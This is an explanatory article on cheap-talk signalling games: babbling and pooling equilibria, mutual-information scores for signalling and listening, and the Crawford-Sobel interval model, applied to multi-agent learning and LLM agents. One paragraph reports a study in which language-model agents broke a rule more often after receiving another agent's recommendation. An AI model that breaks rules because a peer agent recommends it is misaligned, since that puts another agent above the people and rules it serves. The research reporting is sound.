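# Why agents given a free communication channel often fail to use it, and what message costs change

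## Free messages and the equilibrium in which they mean nothing

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that is free to send and receive, commits nobody to anything, and can't be verified by an outsider. Telling a colleague which meeting room is empty is cheap talk, but earning a degree to impress an employer is not, because the degree takes years of work. Artificial agents also exchange cheap talk when researchers train several programs to work together and give them a free message channel, as they often do. The programs could often do better by using the channel, yet many end up sending messages unrelated to what they have observed, or acting the same way whichever message arrives.

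In this literature, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines an agent's policy as a mapping from states of the world to actions, and its reward as a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, collects rewards and adjusts its policy by trial and error to raise its expected total reward, without being shown the right answers.

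Game theorists call a policy a "strategy" and a reward a "payoff." Their central idea is the Nash equilibrium, or simply equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Because the definition covers only changes by a single agent, two agents can be in an equilibrium even though both would get higher payoffs if they changed strategies together.

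*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) answers economists who ask why anyone would tell the truth when talk is free. Cheap talk does not affect payoffs directly, but it still affects them through the listener. A misinformed listener makes mistakes, which also hurt the speaker when the two share an interest.

### A game with two states and two messages

The simplest setting for this comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) defended, against W. V. Quine, the idea that signs can get their meaning by convention. Lewis began from cases like Paul Revere's lantern code (Planer and Godfrey-Smith 2020, *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*). The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston hangs one lantern if the British are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea. The sexton can see the army but can only signal, while Revere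 can prepare the defences but sees only the lanterns.

In a simple Lewis signalling game, the world is in state A or state B, each with probability one half. One agent, the sender, sees the state and sends one of two messages, m1 or m2. The other agent, the receiver, sees the message but not the state, and picks act A or act B. Both agents get 1 if the act matches the state and 0 if it doesn't. The rules don't tie either message to a state.

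Suppose the receiver ignores the messages and picks act A with some fixed probability q. The act is right with probability q in state A and 1 − q in state B, so the average payoff is ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½ for any q. If instead the sender sends m1 in state A and m2 in state B, and the receiver answers m1 with act A and m2 with act B, every act matches the state and both agents get 1. A protocol is a shared code of this kind, in which the sender maps information to messages and the receiver maps messages to acts. The opposite protocol, with m1 for B and m2 for A, works equally well.

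Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, lists the four fixed rules available to each agent. For each pairing of rules, the table gives the average payoff, which is the same for both agents.

| Sender's rule | Receiver: m1→A, m2→B | Receiver: m1→B, m2→A | Receiver: always A | Receiver: always B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 in A, m2 in B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
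| m2 in A, m1 in B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| always m1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| always m2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Six of the sixteen pairs are equilibria. Two are the protocols, where either agent would fall from 1 to 0.5 or 0 by switching alone. The other four are in the bottom right corner, where the sender always sends the same message and the receiver always chooses the same act. If either agent there changes its rule alone, the payoff stays at 0.5. To reach 1, both agents have to switch to matching rules. If the sender uses one protocol and the receiver uses the opposite one, they get 0, which is worse than guessing.

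### Why babbling is always an equilibrium

Agents can also act at random instead of following fixed rules. The standard example of a channel that carries no information comes from a sender that picks its messages at random, ignoring the state. Suppose the sender in the two-state game tosses a coin and sends m1 on heads and m2 on tails, while the receiver always picks act A. Checking each side in turn shows that this is an equilibrium.

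1. The receiver's position comes first. Since m1 is as likely in state A as in state B, seeing m1 leaves the odds where they were: the probability of state A is (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½. The same holds for m2. After either message, act A pays 0.5 on average and so does act B, so the receiver cannot gain by changing.
2. The sender faces a receiver that picks act A whatever it hears. In state A both agents get 1, in state B both get 0, and the message alters neither result. Messages are free, so the sender cannot save anything by choosing one over the other. It cannot gain by changing either.

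In what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, the sender's messages are unrelated to what it knows, and the receiver ignores them. This is an equilibrium because neither agent gains by changing its behavior alone.

The argument hardly depends on the details of the game. Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007) gives it for any cheap-talk game, defined as one in which payoffs depend on the sender's information and the receiver's action but not on the message itself. If the messages are noise, the receiver's best reply to every message is the action that looks best on the information it already had. Because the receiver always takes the same action and messages are free, sending noise is as good for the sender as any other strategy. If sending m1 reduced the sender's payoff, a sender whose messages were ignored would no longer be indifferent and would stop sending m1. Sobel's one condition is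 that the game has an equilibrium, and finite games such as this one always do.

The same thing happens with more than two agents. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, takes any game in which agents hold private information and adds a round of free messages before they act. The messages can create new equilibria, but every equilibrium of the original game survives, with the messages as noise that everyone ignores.

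Shared interests do not rule out babbling. It is still an equilibrium in the two-state game, where the sender and the receiver have identical payoffs and would both double their earnings with a protocol. The game also has no equilibrium between pure noise and a full protocol. If the receiver is even slightly more likely to choose act A after m1 than after m2, the sender does best by always sending m1 in state A and m2 in state B, and the receiver then does best by always following the messages. If the receiver's behaviour does not depend on the message, the messages must be pure noise, because the receiver would gain by following any correlation between message and state.

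### Pooling and silence

A pooling equilibrium looks much like babbling. The sender sends the same message whatever it knows, such as m1 in both state A and state B, so the receiver learns nothing from it. Sobel's glossary defines babbling broadly, as a sender's strategy that does not depend on its information and a receiver's strategy that does not depend on the message. Under that definition, pooling counts as babbling if the receiver ignores the message.

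If the sender pools on m1, sending it in both states, the receiver never sees m2, so the equilibrium depends on a conjecture about how the receiver would respond to m2. Suppose the receiver would answer m1 with act A and m2 with act B. Then a sender in state B would gain by sending m2, and the pooling would break down. In the two-state game, pooling is an equilibrium only if the receiver would respond to both messages in the same way. Economists who study costly signals reject many pooling equilibria as implausible by asking what a sensible receiver would infer from an unexpected message. If the sender instead randomises over all the messages, no message is unexpected. Sobel points out that these tests therefore cannot rule out any equilibrium outcome of a cheap-talk game, because every such outcome can arise from play in which all the messages are used.

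Silence is the absence of a message, while babbling is the absence of correlation between messages and the state. A channel full of messages can therefore carry no information, and silence can carry information if the sender sometimes speaks. Skyrms suggests treating one of the two signals in the two-state game as keeping quiet. "Speak in state A, keep quiet in state B" is then a perfect protocol in which silence conveys half the information, and a sender that never speaks is pooling on the quiet signal. When messages are free, an agent whose receiver ignores it has no reason to prefer silence to noise, so a babbling agent may well send many messages.

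### The same situation in the language of machine learning

For a program trained by reinforcement learning, a cheap-talk channel is an extra output that does not appear in the reward function and that the other agents receive as input at the next step. Garrido-Merchán matches the vocabulary of the two fields term by term, and the table gives the most relevant entries.

| Game theory | Reinforcement learning | In the two-state game |
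|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Policy | The sender's rule from states to messages; the receiver's rule from messages to acts |
| Payoff | Reward | 1 for a match, 0 otherwise |
| Best response | Improving one policy while the others stay fixed | Following m1 and m2 once they track the state |
| Message | Communication action | m1 or m2 |
| Cheap talk | A channel with no cost in the reward | Payoff is the same for m1 and m2, given the act |
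| Babbling equilibrium | A channel that the agents ignore | Average payoff 0.5 |
| Informative equilibrium | A learned protocol in use | Average payoff 1 |
| Pooling equilibrium | A protocol that hides the sender's information | m1 in both states |
| Sender's bias | Mismatch between the two reward functions | Zero: the payoffs are identical |

Garrido-Merchán argues that when two trained agents ignore their channel, the training run has converged correctly to one of the equilibria of the game the engineer set, and that the remedy is some device for steering the agents to a different equilibrium. An engineer may instead suspect a bug or widen the channel, but a wider channel only gives the agents more ways to babble. Planer and Godfrey-Smith draw a related contrast between Lewis and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon assumed a willing sender and receiver and worked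 out what the channel had to be like, while Lewis assumed a channel and worked out why anybody would want to send or receive.

### The puzzle

An equilibrium is only a possible outcome, and Farrell and Rabin think that among people this one is absurd. In their example, a company called Rayco is hiring Sally for either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, while Rayco thinks the odds are even. Both want her in the job that suits her. Rayco gains 1 from a good match in the demanding job, 3 from a good match in the undemanding one, and nothing from a bad match. If Rayco ignores what Sally says, the demanding job is worth 0.5 to it on average and the undemanding one 1.5, so it always offers the undemanding job. Rayco then averages 1.5 instead of the 2 it would average by believing her, and a high-ability Sally gets 0 instead of 2.

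No real employer would treat Sally's words as meaningless. Farrell and Rabin say that people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to mislead them. But they concede that without this habit, the babbling outcome might seem the most reasonable, since nothing connects the sounds themselves to Sally's ability.

Agents that learn from scratch have no usual meanings to start from. Large language models learn human language in training, and free conversation helps them. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of language models divided resources with and without a conversation beforehand. Where their goals competed most, conversation raised their joint efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2%. The puzzle of why agents leave a free channel unused therefore concerns those that must build a code out of meaningless symbols.

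Even then, agents sometimes learn to communicate. In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues had small groups of people play Lewis's game. The groups quickly developed conventions, though less reliably when there were more than two states or when one state was more likely than another. A learning algorithm in *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) began with pure babbling and ended with highly informative messages. Other learners benefit much less from a channel. In one simulated arena in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026), the scores of agents with a learned channel fell into the same two clusters as the scores of silent agents, and the channel only moved a few more training runs into the better cluster.

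Agents can communicate for free and often stand to gain from it, yet they frequently fail to do so. The proof above shows that this failure can be stable, but not why agents arrive at it. There are at least four possible explanations.

Agents may leave a channel unused because there is nothing worth saying. If state A came up 95 times in 100, a receiver that always picked act A would average 0.95, and a perfect protocol could add only 0.05. The agents' interests may also conflict, so that the receiver is right to distrust the sender, a possibility Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled in 1982. Even when a good protocol exists and suits both agents, the learning process may not find it. Or the designer may deduct reward for each message, so that an agent loses reward by sending messages before they mean anything to anyone.

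## How to tell whether a channel is being used

Before deciding which of these explanations fits a group of agents, a researcher has to know whether they are using the channel at all, and counting messages is not enough because babbling agents may send many. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave groups of five copies of a language model a shared message board and logged posting and reading separately. Each agent had to work out hidden mathematical functions from a limited number of test queries. With eight queries per function, agents running Anthropic's Fable 5.1 posted about five messages per group, most of them final summaries written after each agent had solved the task alone. With 16 or 32 queries per function, no Fable 5.1 agent opened any of the others' posts, even when all five were working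 on the same functions.

The number of posts was also a poor guide to how much the channel helped. Groups running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages and raised their average score by 0.104, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Groups running Google's Argon 4 posted about 29 and raised theirs by 0.314, from 0.629 to 0.943.

### Signalling and listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) splits communication into two conditions that researchers can test separately. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. An agent shows positive listening if messages from another agent change its behaviour. Almost any agent with a channel meets both conditions slightly, so it is more useful to measure how strongly it signals or listens.

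Signaling and listening can each occur without the other in the two-state game. Suppose the sender sends m1 in state A and m2 in state B, but the receiver always picks act A. The sender signals perfectly and the receiver does not listen. Now suppose the sender chooses its message by coin toss, and the receiver answers m1 with act A and m2 with act B. The receiver listens perfectly, but the messages carry no information about the state. Both pairs average 0.5, the same as a pair with no channel.

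Agents can signal and listen and still earn a low reward. For example, a sender and a receiver with opposite protocols signal and listen perfectly but earn 0. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues trained agents directly to signal and to listen, and noted that most policies that do both as much as possible do not earn a high reward.

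### Mutual information

Researchers usually measure the strength of such a relationship with mutual information, which is the amount that learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a state x and a message m, the formula is

I = Σ p(x, m) × log [ p(x, m) / (p(x) × p(m)) ]

where the sum runs over every combination of state and message. The fraction compares how often the two occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated.

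Suppose the sender in the two-state game tries to send m1 in state A and m2 in state B but succeeds only 80% of the time. Each state and each message still comes up half the time, so each combination would have probability 0.25 if messages and states were unrelated.

| Combination | Actual probability | If unrelated | Contribution, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, m1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.4 × log₂ 1.6 = 0.271 |
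| State A, m2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 × log₂ 0.4 = −0.132 |
| State B, m1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.132 |
| State B, m2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.271 |

The total is 0.278 bits. A sender that tossed a coin would score 0, and one that never made a mistake would score 1 bit, the maximum for two equally likely states. With natural logarithms, the total is 0.193 nats out of a possible 0.693.

Honest and accurate messages can also score 0. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. Each reports the probability that the two match. If both connectors are equally likely, each agent correctly reports 50% whichever connector it saw, so the reports reveal nothing. If the agents had named the connectors, they would have known whether the two matched.

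### Three scores for a channel

Speaker consistency is the mutual information between a sender's message and the sender's own later action. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for simulated agents that clean a river and pick apples. An agent that emitted a particular symbol whenever it was about to clean, and at no other time, would score high. The score measures only signalling, so it can be high even if the receiver ignores the messages, as the review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) warns.

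Instantaneous coordination, also from Jaques and colleagues, is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other agent's next action. It is meant to measure listening, but it pools all rounds, which can hide listening that depends on the situation. Suppose the receiver in the two-state game also sees a lamp. When the lamp is on, act A is right in state A and act B is right in state B. When it is off, the acts swap. A receiver that needs the message in every round and uses it perfectly will respond to m1 with act A half the time and act B the other half. Over many rounds the message and the action look unrelated, and the score is 0.

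A high score can also occur when the receiver isn't listening. Lowe and colleagues treat a high score as sufficient evidence of listening, but this holds only if the receiver has no other source for the information in the message. If both agents can see the state, the sender can announce it while the receiver ignores the message and acts on its own view. The message and the action then match every time, so the score is at its maximum.

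Measuring the causal influence of communication avoids both errors, because the researcher changes the message and watches what the receiver does. Jaques et al. and Lowe et al. developed versions of this measure at about the same time. It works as follows for one round of the two-state game.

1. Fix the round, including everything the receiver can see apart from the message.
2. Give the receiver m1 and record its action probabilities. Suppose it picks act A with probability 0.9.
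3. Keep everything else the same, give it m2 instead, and record the probabilities again. Suppose it now picks act A with probability 0.1.
4. Average the two responses. If the messages have equal weight, the average probability of act A is 0.5. This is how the receiver would look to someone who did not know which message it had received.
5. Measure how far each response lies from the average. For m1 this is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.531 bits. For m2 it is the same, so the round scores 0.531.
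6. Repeat for many rounds and average the scores.

A receiver that ignores messages has the same action probabilities in steps 2 and 3, so it scores 0 even if it can see the state itself. The lamp does not distort the score either, because the comparison is within a single round, and the lamp does not change during a round.

In step 4, Lowe and colleagues weight each message by the probability that the sender would send it in that round. If the sender is certain to send m1 in state A, m2 has no weight in that round, and the score is 0 however closely the receiver listens. To detect listening to a consistent sender, researchers have to give weight to messages the sender would not have sent.

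Averaging over time can also hide brief periods of influence. Jaques and colleagues, who rewarded agents for influencing one another, found that an agent's influence rose above its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Most of the time, a receiver has no reason to change its plans. A message may also matter long after it arrives. To account for this, Eccles and colleagues compared the receiver's action probabilities given the whole history of messages with those of a second version of its policy, trained to predict its actions from the same history with the messages blanked out.

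### Agents that signalled to nobody

Lowe and colleagues showed why such care is necessary by training pairs of agents on matrix games, in which each agent picks an action and a table gives both agents' payoffs for every pair of actions. Each agent sent one free message before acting. Both could see the whole table, and their interests overlapped only partly. The agents had two, four or eight actions to choose from, and slightly more messages than actions.

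When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate under any payoff table the researchers tried. Speaker consistency was 0.000 even in the "battle of the sexes," where two agents want to do the same thing but disagree about which, and announcing a choice would be an obvious way to coordinate. Each agent could adapt to what the other kept doing, so there was no uncertainty for a message to remove.

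The researchers then drew new payoffs at random in every round, which made the other agent's action harder to predict. In the games with two actions, speaker consistency rose to 0.202 nats, close to the score of the sender in the example above that gets its message right 80% of the time. Random messages scored 0.001. Plots of the policies showed one agent clearly announcing its next action.

To test whether the announcements had any effect, Lowe and colleagues trained more agents in the same way but replaced each message with a random one before delivering it. An agent's messages could then no longer affect the other agent, yet they were just as consistent with the sender's own actions. The researchers also tried agents whose message output received no training, and agents with separate neural networks for messages and actions.

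| Training set-up | Speaker consistency, 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions | Average reward, 2 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 | 1.43 |
| Messages scrambled before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 | 1.42 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 1.39 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 1.41 |

The differences in reward are within the margin of error, so the agents did equally well whether or not their messages arrived. In 89.3% of the test games with two actions and 99.9% of those with eight, the causal influence score was also within 2% of the value it takes when changing the message has no effect.

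The signalling came from the design of the network. In the normal set-up, shared layers process the payoffs and feed two small output layers, one that chooses the action and one that chooses the message. The action layer can choose well only if the shared layers separate rounds that call for the first action from rounds that call for the second. The message layer receives the same separated input, so even with random weights it will tend to give different messages to the two groups, and its messages will line up with the actions. When Lowe and colleagues gave messages their own network, this link between messages and actions almost vanished.

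This does not explain why the receivers did not use the information, since an accurate announcement might be useful even if it arose by accident. Probes, small networks trained to predict one agent's action from the information available to the other, were almost as accurate without the message. The payoff table, which both agents could see, already provided most of the information in the message. Signalling without listening could therefore last here, because the receivers had almost nothing to gain from listening. In the two-state game, by contrast, a receiver that ignored a perfect signaller could double its payoff by listening.

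Results were similar for agents that remembered the previous five rounds and were trained with a different algorithm. Lowe and colleagues conjecture that the problem can arise wherever messages and actions share layers, a common design in reinforcement learning, but they do not claim that the problem itself is common.

### Which tests to trust

| Test | What a positive result supports | How it can mislead |
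|---|---|---|
| Train agents with and without a channel, and compare rewards | The channel makes a difference | Agents may listen without earning more |
| Delete the messages after training, and see whether reward falls | Little on its own | The receiver may fail because the input is unfamiliar |
| Speaker consistency | The sender signals | The receiver may ignore the messages |
| Instantaneous coordination | The receiver's actions vary with the messages | Both agents may be reacting to the same thing |
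| Causal influence of communication | The receiver listens | The messages may be useless or false |
| Check whether the receiver's weights on the message input are all zero | The receiver cannot be listening | Weights above zero prove nothing |

Deleting the messages can make agents do worse even if the messages carried no information, because a neural network can fail on inputs unlike those in its training data. Suppose the sender in the two-state game always sends m1. The message then carries no information, but the receiver's network may come to treat the m1 input as a constant that it adds to every calculation. If a researcher replaces m1 with zeros, the constant disappears and the receiver's choices shift. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend training a second set of agents from scratch without a channel.

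Researchers still use the shortcut. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) replaced every message with 0 after training, found that the success rate fell from 89.4%, and concluded that the agents were actively using the messages. This test is stronger than most because 0 was one of the two messages the agents normally sent, so the receiver had seen it before. However, the receiver had never encountered a partner that sent 0 in every situation.

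The meanings of the score names have also changed between papers. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines "speaker consistency" as the similarity between messages that agents send about the same type of event, and positive listening as the gain in reward when communication is on. Its figures therefore cannot be compared with those of Lowe and colleagues.

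In experiments with language models, the measured effect of a message depends on what replaces it. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) tested teams in which one agent chose an action after receiving a recommendation from the others, and varied only the message. When the direct action would break a rule, the agent broke it 21.4% of the time with the real message, 5.0% with a neutral message in the same format, and 1.0% with no message. Comparing the real message only with silence would attribute to its content an effect that came partly from receiving any message at all.

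*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) takes this further with agents that pass each other internal numerical states instead of text. It replaces the message about the current problem with one the same sender produced for a different problem. On a set of school mathematics questions, the channel changed a small model's accuracy by only −1.00 percentage points, the net of two larger effects. A message about the wrong problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and the right content then raised it by 5.17. On harder mathematics the channel added 15.00 points, of which 8.33 remained when the message was about the wrong problem. More than half of that gain did not depend on what the sender had said about the problem, so Lowe and colleagues' rule that a rise in reward shows communication needs a qualification for these systems. The samples were small, at 100 and 60 questions.

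Rewards can also understate how much agents use the messages they receive. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), pairs of coding agents added different features to the same program. Messages substantially reduced the number of conflicts when the researchers merged the two agents' code, so the agents were responding to them, but they did not raise the rate at which pairs completed the task. Chu and Shen found a simpler failure, in which an agent that received a complete table of 1,024 entries looked up the right one in only 22 of 25 cases. The same model got all 25 right with eight times the reasoning allowance.

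### Perfect coordination with different readings

A pair of agents can pass every test above without sharing a code. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), two agents played a version of the two-state game, taking turns as sender and receiver. The sender could not see the receiver's act, and neither agent knew in advance which act suited which state. After 10,000 rounds, the agents earned the maximum reward of 1.00 every time, but the receiver did what the sender would have done with the same message in only 49% of rounds.

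The average combines runs with opposite results. In about 40% of the runs the two agents always interpreted the messages in the same way, and in another 40% they never did. The second kind of pair still succeeds because each direction of communication has its own working protocol, and the two protocols are opposites. For example, agent X sends m1 in state A and agent Y responds with act A, but Y sends m1 in state B and X responds with act B. Both agents signal and listen perfectly and earn full reward, so neither has any reason to change.

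Kondylidis and colleagues added a third agent, and after another 10,000 rounds the average reward had recovered only to 0.80. The groups that had begun with a shared reading of the messages adapted, but most of the others did not. When three agents played together from the start and each could meet any other, they nearly always ended with the same reading, and they adapted well to a fourth. This is because the third agent, Z, has a single rule for answering m1, so X and Y have to send m1 in the same state if Z is to answer them both correctly. When the researchers kept two of the three agents apart, the groups still reached almost perfect reward, but their reward fell to 0.71 once those two could meet.

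In games with richer objects to describe, success is also weak evidence of what messages mean. In a discrimination game, the receiver has to pick out the object the sender saw from a set of candidates. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) shows that agents can solve such games with codes no person would find natural, which helps explain why agents trained on these games also do well when the objects are random noise.

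## When free messages can carry information: shared and conflicting interests

Two agents may leave a channel unused because no free message could have helped them. Game theorists have shown that whether a free message can help depends on how closely the sender's interests match the receiver's. Their results apply to people, firms and programs, provided each agent plays its best response to the other. The results don't cover how agents come to play this way.

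### Fully shared interests

If both agents rank the possible actions in the same order in every state, a perfect code is an equilibrium. The sender reports the state truthfully, and the receiver believes the report and takes the action it likes best in that state. The sender also likes that action best, so it cannot gain by lying. The two payoffs need not be equal. In Farrell and Rabin's hiring example, Sally and Rayco gain different amounts from a good match, but Sally tells the truth because the job that suits Rayco is always the one she wants.

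Messages can fully reveal the state even when the sender's and receiver's interests partly conflict. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), from an MIT course on game theory, gives the exact condition for a receiver with a single best action in each state. In every state, the sender must like the receiver's best action for that state at least as much as the receiver's best action for any other state.

Suppose the state is 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The receiver wants its action to equal the state, and the sender wants the action to be higher than the state by an amount b. Each prefers actions closer to its ideal. With b = 0.1, a sender in state 0 would like the action 0.1. Reporting the true state leads to the action 0, while claiming the state is 0.25 leads to the action 0.25, which is further from 0.1, so the sender tells the truth. With b = 0.1875, exaggerating leads to the closer action, so the sender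 no longer reports every state truthfully. The threshold is 0.125, half the gap between states. Agents with only a few well-separated things to report can therefore communicate truthfully despite a small disagreement.

### When no free message can help

At the other extreme, the sender wants the same response from the receiver no matter what the sender knows. Sobel gives a short argument from three premises that free messages are then useless.

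1. A message affects the sender only through the receiver's response, because talk is free.
2. Every kind of sender ranks the receiver's possible responses in the same order, with no ties.
3. In equilibrium, each sender picks the message that brings the response it likes best.

Suppose two messages in use led to different responses. By the second premise, all senders would prefer the same one of those responses, so by the third, nobody would send the message that led to the other. All messages in use must therefore lead to the same response, and a receiver that always responds the same way does no better than one with no channel.

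Farrell and Rabin's second version of the hiring game is an example of this. The demanding job now pays better, so Sally wants it whatever her ability. She gets 2 from it in either case, while a low-ability Sally gets only 1 from the undemanding job. If saying "my ability is high" won her the demanding job, a low-ability Sally would say it too. Rayco would then learn nothing from the claim and would offer the undemanding job, as it does when it ignores her. A high-ability Sally would lose out, although both she and Rayco would gain if she could prove her ability. A costly signal such as a degree avoids this problem by breaking the first premise.

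Free messages are also useless in a zero-sum game, in which one agent gains exactly what the other loses. Let v be the most the receiver can earn on average without any information. The receiver can always ignore the messages and earn v, so it earns at least v in any equilibrium. It can't earn more than v in equilibrium, because the sender would then switch to sending the same message in every state, which gives the receiver no information and limits it to v. In the two-state game, v is one half. If the sender earned 1 for every mismatch and the receiver answered m1 with act A, the sender would soon send m1 in state B.

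The zero-sum result requires the agents' interests to be exactly opposed. Wolitzky notes that it does not extend to agents that rank the actions in opposite orders but differ in how much they care about each step in the ranking.

### Partly shared interests

Most interesting cases lie between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model of such cases. The state t is a number between 0 and 1. In the leading example, every value is equally likely, the receiver's payoff from an action a is −(a − t)², and the sender's is −(a − t − b)², with b greater than 0. The receiver wants the action to equal the state, and the sender wants it to be higher by b. Sobel suggests thinking of t as the right amount to spend on a public project, and the sender as an expert who favours spending a bit more.

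With a continuous state, any bias rules out exact reporting, because the sender can always claim a state slightly higher than the true one. If the receiver took exact figures at face value, the sender would report t + b, where t is the true state and b is the bias. If the receiver subtracted c from every claim, the sender would report t + b + c. Farrell and Rabin point out that a message can still be meaningful without being precise. If the receiver recognises only a few vague claims, even the smallest available exaggeration may be too large to benefit the sender.

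The equilibria follow in five steps.

1. Take two messages, one bringing a lower action and one a higher action. The sender prefers whichever action is closer to t + b. As t rises, this preference switches once, from the lower action to the higher. The states in which the sender induces the same action therefore form an interval, and the intervals divide up the whole line from 0 to 1. Call the boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_N = 1.
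2. A receiver that knows only that the state lies between two boundaries, with every value equally likely, makes the smallest average squared error by choosing the midpoint.
3. At each boundary tᵢ, the sender must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. If it strictly preferred the higher one, senders slightly below the boundary would prefer it as well and would switch. The sender's ideal action at the boundary therefore lies halfway between the two midpoints:

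   tᵢ + b = ½ × [ (tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2 ]

4. Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

   tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

   so each interval is 4b longer than the one before it.
5. If the first interval has length L, the N lengths are L, L + 4b, L + 8b and so on. They add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L has to be positive, an equilibrium with N intervals exists only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. Whenever that condition holds, the steps can be run backwards to construct the equilibrium.

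High claims have to be vaguer than low ones because the sender is always tempted to exaggerate. A sender just below the boundary between two claims makes the lower one only because the higher one covers so wide a range that the receiver's response would overshoot what the sender wants.

When the bias b is 0.05, three intervals are possible because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6 is below 1, but four are not because the same calculation gives 1.2. The first interval has length L = (1 − 0.6)/3 = 0.133, and each later one is 0.2 longer than the one before, so the second is 0.333 and the third is 0.533. The cuts therefore fall at 0.133 and 0.467. At the first cut, the sender would like the action 0.183, which is 0.117 away from both 0.067 and 0.3, the actions for the intervals on either side. The table gives all the equilibria at this bias, with each agent's average loss.

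| Intervals | Cuts | Receiver's actions | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | none | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.067, 0.3, 0.733 | 0.016 | 0.018 |

The sender's loss is always the receiver's loss plus b², here 0.0025, so on average both agents prefer more intervals. Both would prefer a perfect code even more, since it would cut the receiver's loss to 0 and the sender's to 0.0025. The sender's freedom to exaggerate hurts the sender too, because the receiver adjusts for the exaggeration.

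As the bias grows, the number of possible intervals shrinks.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Receiver's loss at best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 22 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (babbling) | 0.083 |

An equilibrium with two intervals requires b < 0.25, because at b = 0.25 the first interval would have zero length. When b is 0.25 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information, even though both agents still want a higher action in a higher state.

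Crawford and Sobel proved the interval result for a much wider class of preferences. Their theorem is correct, but Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the proof, gave a counterexample and supplied a corrected proof.

### A ceiling on information

At b = 0.05, the model allows babbling, two intervals or three, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't favour any of them. The model therefore limits how much a free message can convey but doesn't predict how much it will. A pair of agents that babbled or used three intervals at this bias would be consistent with the model, but a pair that used ten would not. Experimenters have since tested this limit on both people and learning algorithms.

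The ceiling shows whether conflict of interest explains why agents leave a channel unused. At a bias of 0.3, the model fully accounts for their babbling, and an engineer who wants informative messages has to change the payoffs. Conflict of interest does not explain babbling at a bias of 0.05 or zero.

Economists who apply the model usually assume that the agents reach the equilibrium with the most intervals, because both agents prefer it on average before the sender learns the state. Once the sender knows the state, it may prefer a less informative equilibrium. At b = 0.05, a sender in state 0.45 wants the action 0.5, which babbling delivers, while the three-interval equilibrium would give it 0.3. In *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) point out that when there are several equilibria, a sender in some state always gets its favourite action from babbling. They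 conclude that the average benefit is not a compelling reason to expect the informative outcome.

### Attempts to choose among the equilibria

Several theorists have looked for a better reason, and most of their proposals start from messages that already mean something.

In a 1993 paper, Joseph Farrell considered a sender who departs from an equilibrium by making a new statement, or neologism, such as "the state is in the set G". The statement is credible if precisely the senders in G would gain from the receiver believing it. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no such statement exists. Babbling in the two-state game is not neologism-proof. Suppose the receiver always picks act A, and the sender says "the state is B". If the receiver believed it and switched to act B, a sender in state B would gain 1 and a sender in state A would lose 1. Only a sender in state B has a reason to say it,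 so the receiver should believe it.

The argument works only if the receiver understands the words. Farrell and Rabin call this the rich-language assumption, under which listeners may disbelieve a message but always understand it. The assumption does not hold for agents that start with meaningless symbols.

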